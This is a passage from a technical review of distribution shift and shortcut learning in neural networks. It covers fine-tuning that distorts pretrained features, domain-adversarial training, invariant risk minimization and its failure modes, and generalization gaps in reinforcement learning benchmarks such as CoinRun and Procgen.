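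Other training choices can change the representation. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates made neurons in the last hidden layer respond more selectively to the core feature. This is compatible with the results on group DRO, because a classifier may be able to extract a feature equally well whether a few neurons respond to it strongly or many respond to it weakly.

### When the core feature is noisier or harder to learn

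The bird always determines the label in Waterbirds, while the background is wrong 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show what changes when the core feature is the less reliable of the two. In a simplified version of their linear model, the label $y$ equals the core feature $s$ plus noise with standard deviation $\eta_c$, and in training the shortcut $a$ equals $y$ plus noise with standard deviation $\eta_s$. The best prediction on the training distribution is a weighted average:

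$$h = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,a, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}.$$

Suppose the representation consists of this single number. At test time the shortcut is pure noise with standard deviation $\eta_s$, and a new final layer can only rescale $h$. Dividing by $\alpha$ restores $s$, but it also multiplies the shortcut's noise by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$. The expected squared error is then

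$$\eta_c^2\left(1 + \frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right),$$

where $\eta_c^2$ is the part that no method could avoid. If the core feature is half as noisy as the shortcut, the error is 1.25 times the minimum. If it is twice as noisy, the error is five times the minimum (a smaller rescaling can reduce this somewhat). The fault is now in the representation, which has mixed the two features so that no final layer can separate them. Colored MNIST is on the wrong side of this line, because shape disagrees with 25% of the training labels and colour with only about 15%.

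Ye and colleagues tested the prediction on Waterbirds by giving some birds the wrong label while keeping the background wrong 5% of the time. They trained a new final layer in every case and evaluated it on correct labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies, with groups defined by background alone:

| Wrong bird labels | Pretrained features | After ordinary training | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
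| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

Training on Waterbirds improved the features by 1.8 points when the labels were clean and made them 5.5 points worse at 10% label noise. The new final layers were also trained on noisy labels, but so were those added to the pretrained features, which hardly suffered. *Freeze then Train* avoids most of the damage by keeping a quarter of the features as a fixed summary of the pretrained representation and training the rest. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified training examples, fell from 93.3% to 78.6%, presumably because many of those examples were mislabelled.

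Even without noise, gradient starvation can slow the learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues calculate by how much for a network that has already learned a shortcut agreeing with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. If the network's confidence in the shortcut matches its reliability, the error signal is $1-\lambda$ on examples where the shortcut is right and $\lambda$ where it is wrong. The average is

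$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda),$$

compared with 1/2 for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient for the core feature therefore shrinks by a factor of $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.19 for $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.04 for $\lambda = 0.99$. The simpler the shortcut, the earlier this slowdown begins. If training ends before the network has learned the core feature, a new final layer will find little to use.

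### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

If pretraining supplies most of the useful features, training the whole network afterwards can damage them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen without noise or a shortcut.

Suppose the correct output is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has produced the perfect feature $h = x_1 + x_2$. The final layer multiplies $h$ by a number $v$, which starts at 0. Training only the final layer on data where $x_2$ is always 0 gives $v = 2$, so the prediction $2x_1 + 2x_2$ is correct everywhere.

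Fine-tuning also changes the feature, $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where both coefficients start at 1. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $b_j$ is

$$2\,(v h - y)\,v\,x_j.$$

For $b_2$ this is always zero, because $x_2 = 0$ throughout training, so $b_2$ stays at 1. Meanwhile, $b_1$ and $v$ grow together until $v b_1 = 2$. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its initial value of 1, so training ends at $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$. The prediction is now

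$$2x_1 + 1.25\,x_2,$$

which is still perfect on the training data. But at the test point $(0, 1)$ it gives 1.25 instead of 2.

This is a case of misalignment. Fitting the training data requires $v = 1.25$ and fitting inputs along $x_2$ requires $v = 2$, so no single final layer works for both, although one did with the original feature. The example also suggests training the final layer first and fine-tuning afterwards as a remedy. If fine-tuning starts with $v = 2$, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change.

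Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on real networks, averaging over six training distributions and ten shifted test sets:

| Procedure | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training only the final layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Final layer first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three of the ten test sets account for most of the 6.9-point difference between the first two rows. On the other seven, training only the final layer was better by about one point on average. Two of the three are variants of ImageNet, one of artistic renditions and the other of unusually difficult photographs, and both were tested with CLIP. Since CLIP's pretraining data included many drawings and paintings, fine-tuning it on ImageNet may have damaged features it had learned from them.

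Fine-tuning did better than training only the final layer when the shift was small, as on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set (92.3% against 82.7%), and when the pretrained features were poor. In one test with a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning reached 71% out of distribution and final-layer training reached 66%.

The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the accuracy figures. In the two-dimensional example, the features of inputs along $x_2$ do not change at all. On real animal photographs, however, fine-tuning moved the representations of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. When Kumar and colleagues trained the final layer first, both distances were more than 15 times smaller. They also ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that fine-tuning ran for too long. Even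 when they used the test data to choose when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the final layer.

### When each failure dominates

On Waterbirds, the errors came mostly from the final layer, whereas Galstyan and colleagues found signs of information loss on the tissue images in Camelyon17. The type of shift differs between these experiments. Waterbirds contains every combination of bird and background, and only the proportions change at test time, while the test images in Camelyon17 come from a new hospital. The Waterbirds networks were also pretrained, whereas the networks that lost information on the tissue images were not.

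Pretraining looks like the more important difference. A frozen pretrained network did well at the same new hospital, so a new environment does not necessarily cause a network to lose information. Networks without pretraining did badly on Waterbirds even with a new final layer, although 4,795 images may be too few to learn about birds from scratch.

A network can learn the core feature without pretraining if predicting the training labels requires it. The networks trained on digits paired with vehicles had no pretraining, yet they represented the vehicle well once the digit didn't match the label in 1% of training images. When the digit always matched, the networks could predict every label without the vehicle.

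Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained a classifier on features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. They argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. But as with the classifiers on single intermediate layers, the gain could come partly from attributes that are still present in the last layer but easier to read from earlier ones.

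Shortcuts can also mislead classifiers in early layers. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested networks that learn new sound classes from one or five examples each, with background noise as the shortcut. In a four-layer network, changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points at every layer, including the first. In a deeper network, with five examples per class, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points when measured after the first block and by about 10 at the end. Late layers discarding information cannot explain the drop already present at the first layer or block.

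Most of these experiments, including the main ones by Hill and colleagues (2025) and Holstege and colleagues (2026), used networks the size of ResNet-50 or BERT. Current language models are far larger and pretrained on much broader data, which should make missing features rarer and misreading relatively more common. This prediction extrapolates from small networks, and fine-tuning on narrow data could still distort the pretrained features.

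## Training representations to be the same across environments

If a tumour classifier fails at a new hospital because its representation fits the training hospitals too closely, one possible remedy is to train the representation to be the same across hospitals. Researchers call this invariance, but they define it differently. Some methods try to make images from different hospitals indistinguishable in the representation. Others allow the representation to differ between hospitals, as long as the same final layer works best for all of them.

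### A bound on the test error

The case for making environments indistinguishable rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues developed between 2006 and 2010. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, call it the foundation of many later methods. It applies to classifiers with two classes. Let $L_p(f)$ and $L_q(f)$ be the error rates of a classifier $f$ on the training and test distributions. Apart from a term for limited data, every $f$ in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers, satisfies

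$$L_q(f) \le L_p(f) + d(p,q) + e^*.$$

The last term is the total error of the best shared classifier, $e^* = \min_{f'}\,[L_p(f') + L_q(f')]$. The distance $d(p,q)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the best shared classifier. If $f$ is wrong on a test example, then either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $L_q(f)$ is at most $L_q(f^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on test inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on training inputs by at most $d(p,q)$. On training inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $L_p(f) + L_p(f^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

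Suppose $f$ has an error of 4% at hospital A. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate differs most between the hospitals disagrees on 5% of the images from A and 35% of those from B, so the distance is 0.30. The best shared classifier has errors of 2% and 3% at the two hospitals, so $e^* = 0.05$. The error of $f$ at hospital B is then at most 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.39, or 39%.

Estimating the distance requires images from both hospitals but no diagnoses from B. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a common approximation that trains a classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart. If the classifier's error is $\epsilon$, the estimate is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which runs from 0 when the classifier can only guess to 2 when it is always right. Calculating $e^*$, however, requires test labels.

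### Adversarial training

The bound also holds for classifiers that receive the representation $h(x)$ instead of $x$. The distance then depends on how much the distribution of $h(x)$ differs between the two environments, and training can reduce it by changing $h$.

Ganin and colleagues' method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), does this with labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the test distribution. Its shared layers compute $h(x)$ and feed two classifiers, one for the label and one for the environment. Each classifier learns to reduce its own loss. The shared layers learn to reduce the label loss but to *increase* the environment loss, so each of their parameters $\theta$ follows the rule

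$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{env}}}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second aim. Suppose that increasing $\theta$ would raise the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the environment loss at a rate of 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the bracket is −0.3, so $\theta$ increases. The network accepts slightly worse label predictions in exchange for environments that are harder to tell apart.

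Ganin and colleagues first tried this on points that form two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. The test points formed the same shape, rotated by 35°. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the training points accurately but misclassified some of the rotated ones, while the adversarial network classified both sets perfectly. The method also improved on earlier results for product reviews and photographs. But Zhao and colleagues point out that it failed on some related pairs of datasets, such as MNIST digits for training and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for testing.

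### When the distance is zero and every test answer is wrong

Changing the representation to reduce the distance in the bound can also increase $e^*$ without anyone noticing. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example with a single input $x$. Training inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Test inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is therefore perfect on both.

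Now let the representation $z$ be $x + 1$ for training inputs and $x - 1$ for test inputs:

| Environment | $x$ | Correct label | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Training | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Test | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Test | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

In both environments $z$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the distance is zero. A final layer that outputs 1 when $z > 0.5$ makes no training errors but misclassifies every test example. No other final layer does well in both environments, because any output for a given $z$ is right in one and wrong in the other. The two error rates therefore add up to 1, so $e^*$ has risen from 0 to 1. The bound still holds, but it allows a test error of 100%.

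This is purely a case of misalignment, since a final layer trained on test labels would be perfect. Using $2 - x$ for the test inputs instead would also spread them evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule $z > 0.5$ would then work in both environments. Both representations have zero distance between environments and zero training error, so the adversarial objective has the same value for both.

Making representations the same across environments also forces errors whenever the proportions of the labels change. Suppose half of the training images show tumours but only 10% of the test images do. If the representation has the same distribution in both environments, any final layer predicts tumours equally often in both. If it predicts them for 50% of images, it is wrong on at least 40% of the test images. Lowering that rate to 10% makes it wrong on at least 40% of the training images instead, and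 at any rate in between, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound on this sum that also covers representations that match only approximately, but it is looser, at about 7% in this example.

They then trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digits with different label proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, test accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. The theory predicts this decline, but a growing mismatch between classes, as in the example with $z$, could also cause it.

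*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion. These methods can reliably find the best classifier only if some representation is both invariant and optimal, and even then they may fail.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, does not require the representations to have the same distribution. It looks for a representation on which one final layer is the best possible in every training environment:

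$$\min_{h,\,W}\ \sum_{e} L_e(W h) \quad \text{such that } W \text{ minimizes } L_e(V h) \text{ over all } V, \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $L_e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The method needs data from several labelled environments, but none from the test distribution.

A small regression problem shows how the two kinds of invariance differ. The input $x_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label is $y = x_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and a second input is $x_2 = y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $x_1$ is a cause of the label and $x_2$ an effect. These are the best coefficients in two training environments:

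| Inputs used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on $x_1$ is the same in both environments, and it keeps working if $x_2$ is set to an arbitrary value. A method that matches distributions would reject $x_1$ because the variance of $x_1$ differs between the environments.

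The exact IRM problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They multiply the network's output by a number $w$ and check whether changing $w$ slightly from 1 would reduce the loss in any environment:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e \left[L_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw} L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

In Colored MNIST, colour gives the right label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. Suppose a network outputs $a$ for red images and $-a$ for green ones. If colour is right with probability $c$, the derivative is $a\,(S(a) - c)$, where $S(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the network's confidence. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives a confidence of 0.85, so $a \approx 1.73$. The derivatives are then about 0.087 and −0.087, because the network is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. Shape is right 75%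 of the time in both environments, so a confidence of 0.75 makes both derivatives zero. The loss summed over the two environments is about 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, so colour is the better choice when $\lambda$ is small. Above a $\lambda$ of about 20, shape is better than any rule based on colour alone.

In the experiment, IRM's accuracy was 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% at test. Its test accuracy was far above that of ordinary training and not far below that of a network that saw only greyscale images. However, the DomainBed results showed that IRM's advantage over ordinary training depends largely on using test images to choose the settings.

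### How many environments IRM needs

Colored MNIST has one misleading feature and two training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model that can have more misleading features. Core features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation between *environmental* features and the label varies. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and the representation is linear, IRM finds the best invariant classifier only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the solution that is best by IRM's objective uses environmental features.

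Suppose the two environmental features are $z_1$ for ink marks and $z_2$ for the type of scanner, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. At hospital 1, $z_1$ averages $y$ and $z_2$ averages 0. At hospital 2, $z_1$ averages 0 and $z_2$ averages $y$. Both features have a variance of 1. Neither feature would pass IRM's test alone, because each is useful at only one hospital. But their sum $z_1 + z_2$ averages $y$ and has a variance of 2 at both hospitals, so the same final layer is best for both. That layer predicts the label correctly about 76% of the time at these two hospitals, but only 8% of the time at a third hospital where both features average $-y$.

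In this example, adding the sum to the core features always lowers the training loss, so IRM selects a classifier that uses it. If the core features alone give less than 76% accuracy, even a classifier that ignores the tissue and uses only the sum does better in training. Data from a third hospital would normally reveal the problem, but real images probably have far more environmental features than there are hospitals in any dataset.

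Rosenfeld and colleagues find that, without the assumption of linearity, adding environments may not help unless they roughly cover the possible ones. They construct a representation that contains only the core features for inputs in a region near the training data, and all features for other inputs. With many environmental features, almost no training examples fall outside this region, so the penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, almost all examples fall outside it, and the classifier behaves as if it had been trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy can then be close to zero if the environmental features have reversed their relation to the label.

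This proves that IRM's objective allows such a solution, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent would find it. The same argument applies to several successors of IRM, such as methods that penalize differences in loss between environments.

### Deceptive risk minimization

IRM also requires someone to divide the data into environments, which is awkward when conditions change gradually. Deceptive risk minimization, which Majumdar proposed in 2025, needs only the order in which the data was collected. It trains the representation so that a detector finds no change over time.

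The detector goes through the examples in order. For each one, it measures the distance from the example's representation to the nearest other representation so far, then ranks this distance among the distances for all examples so far. If the data do not change, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that some ranks are more likely than others, and the gambler's capital grows quickly when the data shift. Training minimizes the prediction loss plus a multiple of the gambler's average capital.

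Majumdar tested the method on three problems. On one, a version of Colored MNIST, it did about as well as IRM, which was also given the point at which the colours changed. In another, a simulated robot learned to put a block into a bowl from 300 demonstrations that used three combinations of table and bowl colours. It handled new colours much better than a robot trained in the ordinary way.

The remaining problem had two numerical inputs: a core feature that agreed with the label 75% of the time, and a shortcut whose agreement fell steadily from 100% to 70% during training. At test, the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time. Majumdar reports that accuracy nearly reached the 75% possible from the core feature alone. But when he varied the settings, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%, and was 63% at the settings he lists for the main experiment. The method therefore seems less stable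 than the main result suggests.

Majumdar describes three ways the method can fail. First, the training data may not vary in the ways that matter later. For example, the robot's training data varied only in blue and green, so its representation could still be sensitive to red. Second, the detector may be too weak to pick up a shift that remains in the representation. Third, there may be no representation that removes the shift even though an invariant rule exists, as with $x_1$ in the regression problem.

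### A test on text in 2026

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created shortcuts in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, letting a hidden common cause influence both the label and the inserted words, and selecting examples in a biased way. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, and its relation to the label reversed in the test data.

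IRM did better than ordinary training on test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but worse on in-distribution data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. On real biographies, where gender was the shortcut for predicting a person's profession, IRM raised average test accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. Accuracy on the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, rose from 8% to 47%, still below chance.

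The results were weaker when the shortcut was an actor's name inserted into film reviews. A mild penalty raised test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to misleading names, but test accuracy fell to 70.4%. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that such names already carry meaning from pretraining.

These experiments provide little evidence about learning invariant representations, because the language model, DistilBERT, was frozen, and both IRM and ordinary training adjusted only a linear final layer. The large gains are therefore evidence of misreading, since a better final layer was available on the same representation. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that they built the environments to expose the shortcut, and that fully fine-tuned models might behave differently.

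The strength of the IRM penalty was chosen using out-of-distribution accuracy, which a developer without test data could not measure. Other strengths tried in a preliminary search often gave similar results. But in that search, ordinary training did better than IRM in every case with a hidden common cause, so IRM's benefit in those cases seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

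The examples with $z$ and the ink marks show that neither kind of invariance across the available environments is sufficient for good test performance. Making environments indistinguishable in the representation is also not necessary, and it can remove information that the classifier needs. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the environment can be identified perfectly from the original input, and no shared classifier could be perfect without that information. In the Camelyon17 experiments, networks separated tumours from healthy tissue at new hospitals more reliably even though the hospitals were still easy to tell apart from the networks' representations.

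There is a stronger argument that IRM's kind of invariance is necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues state that, under their causal assumptions, a predictor must be invariant across all environments to have the lowest possible worst-case error over them. But an invariant predictor may not be the most accurate one in the particular new environment a user cares about. If colour still gave the right label for 85% of the test images, the colour rule would be ten percentage points more accurate than the shape rule.

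Developers can check invariance only across the environments they have. A representation that is invariant across the training hospitals may not be invariant at a new hospital that differs from them in ways they did not differ from each other. A low invariance penalty during training does not rule this out.

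## The gap in reinforcement learning and what agents encode about training levels

A tumour classifier has no influence on which images the next hospital sends it. A reinforcement learning agent does influence its own inputs, because each action helps determine the next state. A change in the policy therefore changes the distribution of the data, both during training and afterwards. (The same is true of language models that learn by reinforcement from answers they have written themselves.)

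### Data that depend on the policy

Suppose an agent can reach its goal through either of two corridors. At first it moves at random and sees both equally often. After a few lucky attempts on the left, it chooses the left corridor more often, so it gathers more experience there and gets better at using it. By the end of training, almost all of its data come from the left corridor. If someone blocks that corridor at test time, the agent faces a distribution shift, even though the right corridor was available throughout training.

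Mistakes can also compound. Suppose an agent takes a wrong action on 1% of steps in familiar states, and a wrong action leads to unfamiliar states where the agent does badly. Over an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. A classifier with the same error rate gets only 1% of its images wrong, because a mistake on one image does not affect the next.

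In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out that self-generated data also complicate the usual test on held-out examples. Researchers could withhold part of an agent's experience from training, but this would only test how well the agent uses data once it has them. An agent that had explored only a tiny part of a game could still pass. Witty and colleagues instead classify states by whether and how an agent could reach them. *On-policy* states are the ones the trained policy visits. *Off-policy* states can be reached only by acting differently. *Unreachable* states are valid in the game, but no sequence of actions from the usual starting point leads to them.

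They tested this on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. Their agent used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return of each possible action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In one example, they marked a single segment as already walked, which puts the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, and its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been. When they marked up to four segments or changed the starting position, which had always been the same, the agent often stood still.

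The altered games were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained on them from scratch earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward with marked segments and 90% with random starting positions.

Witty and colleagues also compared activations in the network's last hidden layer and found that the altered states on which the agent did worst were the furthest from its training states. These states resemble the materials that Li and colleagues called representationally out-of-distribution, but the finding is a correlation across a handful of alterations in one game.

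More varied training experience helped the agent generalize. When it took 50 random actions at the start of every training episode, its reward almost doubled, both in the altered games and when it took over from positions that human players had reached. Witty and colleagues also froze the earlier, convolutional layers of several agents and retrained the rest for a game in which the enemies moved differently. The agents with more varied experience had no consistent advantage in that game, so the features in their earlier layers may not have been the reason for the improvement.

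### CoinRun and the number of training levels

Amidar has one fixed starting point, so an agent can do well by learning a single route. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with CoinRun, a game with a practically unlimited supply of levels. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward, without touching an obstacle. Training and test levels come from the same generator, so the difference in performance between them is a sampling gap, and the test can't show what an agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

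Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited number, always for 256 million steps. They used a small network with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. These are the percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
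| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network's gap shrank from 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to less than 2 with 16,000. About a third of that change came from lower training scores. IMPALA had the same gap with 100 levels, but its gap fell to 2 points with only 4,000, and its training scores hardly dropped.

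The number of levels required was surprising at the time, since earlier studies of transfer had used far fewer. Some tasks needed even more levels. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 levels and 12 points with 16,000, and it closed only at 128,000.

In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 training levels to 15.2 with about 410,000. In supervised learning, training scores usually fall as the training set grows, because the model has more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the CoinRun score rose because a larger set includes more levels that teach skills useful on the others.

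They also tried standard remedies for overfitting, using a set of 500 levels. Penalizing large weights, randomly switching off units and covering parts of the image all reduced the gap. The most effective change was to make the agent act more randomly during training, either by replacing some of its actions with random ones or by rewarding it for varying its choices.

### Why unseen levels behave like partly observed ones

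*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason why randomness can help. Imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map at the entrance, or it can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads the map more than 5% of the time in new zoos, it would do better there by looking through the windows.

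A robot that isn't sure how to read the map is in much the same position as one without a map, even though the map shows exactly where the otters are and the task is technically fully observed. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this by starting from the fact that many possible environments are consistent with what an agent has experienced in training. From the agent's point of view, each test episode begins with a random draw of one of these environments, weighted by its plausibility, and the agent isn't told which one it got. They prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this partly observed problem, provided the weights are right.

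To show the consequences, they turned the classification of clothing images into a game. The agent guesses an image's label until it is right and loses one point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, given the training data, an unfamiliar image has a 60% probability of being a sneaker, 30% of being a boot and 10% of being a sandal. If an episode ends after at most 20 guesses, an agent that always guesses "sneaker" loses 20 points in 40% of cases, or 8 points on average. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely loses an average of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$ points.

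An agent can only work down the list if it remembers its earlier guesses. Without memory, its best strategy is to guess at random with fixed probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (about 47%, 33% and 19%). An agent that guesses the true label with probability $\pi$ needs $1/\pi$ guesses on average, and this strategy loses about 1.7 points when there is no limit on guesses.

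Ghosh and colleagues compared three agents that guess the labels of images. One, trained with deep Q-learning, repeated the same wrong guess on unfamiliar images. The other two switched to random guessing or to a process of elimination after a mistake. All three did equally well in training, because they knew the labels of the training images and guessed right the first time, but the agent that repeated its guess did worst on new images.

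This failure doesn't depend on the representation, because all of these strategies can use the same representation and label probabilities. They differ only in what the agent does after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better representations therefore cannot fully solve the problem. A fixed amount of randomness cannot fully solve it either. The randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty, because random moves only waste time in a maze that the agent knows how to solve.

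They implemented this with four policies, each trained on a different but overlapping selection of the 200 training levels of a Procgen game. Training penalized disagreement, and the combined policy kept an action likely if any of the four favoured it. On unseen levels, it did better than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm in this research, in three of four games and about equally well in the fourth. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. With only 50 training levels of the game Maze, PPO's return on unseen levels fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started from.

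### Sampled actions, greedy actions and random play

Few studies compare their agents with random play in this way. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, did so for eight Procgen games and found that the comparison changes the meaning of some results. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels and tested them on 100 others. For each game he had six trained networks, and he ran every network in two ways. A *sampled* action is a random draw from the policy's probabilities, while a *greedy* action is the one with the highest probability. These are average returns on unseen levels:

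| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In miner, sampled actions scored about five times as much as random play, but greedy actions from the same six networks scored less than random play every time. But greedy actions did better than sampled ones in fruitbot, and in starpilot the difference was within the noise.

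The guessing game suggests why greedy actions could be so bad in miner. A greedy agent that makes a useless move and finds itself in the same state will make the same move again, whereas a random one eventually does something else. Keshari considers this plausible but did not test it directly. He did test another explanation. Several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect, so the probability of a move can be split among them. If three ways of moving left have a probability of 15% each and moving up has 20%, a greedy agent moves up, although left has 45% in total. When Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most likely one, the result in miner was still below random play, so split probabilities are probably not the main cause.

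The rule for choosing actions also changes the gap between training and unseen levels. In miner, the gap was 1.55 for sampled actions and 0.61 for greedy ones. Judged by the gap alone, the greedy agent appears to generalize better. In heist, the greedy agent did worse than random play even on its training levels, so its gap of 0.71 is between two scores below chance.

After longer training on Heist (25 million steps), sampled actions scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones, a gap of 3.94. Random play scored 3.15, which suggests that the agents had learned almost nothing they could use on new levels. Of the two network designs that Keshari tested, one had a gap of 4.47 and the other 3.41. The difference was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of which design generalizes better, because both scored close to chance on unseen levels.

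Keshari then examined the evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects released between 2019 and 2025. Eleven of them test agents on unseen levels, and all eleven use sampled actions for PPO and similar algorithms. Nine of these inherit the rule from a default setting or from the training loop rather than setting it explicitly. Published gaps therefore mostly compare scores obtained with the same rule, and Keshari doesn't claim that any of them is wrong. But a reader who downloads such an agent and runs it greedily may get a very different result, and without the score of random play it is hard to tell whether a gap reflects competent play on both training and unseen levels.

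The contrast in miner comes from agents with little training. Most of Keshari's runs lasted 8 million steps with 16 copies of the game in parallel, while 25 million steps and 64 copies are more common. As training concentrates a policy's probability on fewer actions, sampled and greedy actions become more alike. Keshari extended only starpilot, fruitbot and heist to 25 million steps, so it is unclear how a fully trained miner agent would behave. In heist, greedy actions still scored lower than random play after the longer training.

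### Agents that recognize their levels

An agent that solves its training levels but not new ones may have learned to recognize individual levels and recall what works there. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) compare this to speed-running, in which a player who has memorized a level jumps without looking because they know the landing point is clear. A cautious player would do better on new levels but would be slower on familiar ones. Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the true state of the game can perform worse on a finite training set than one that also infers which level it is in. Maximizing the training return can therefore favour the policy that generalizes worse.

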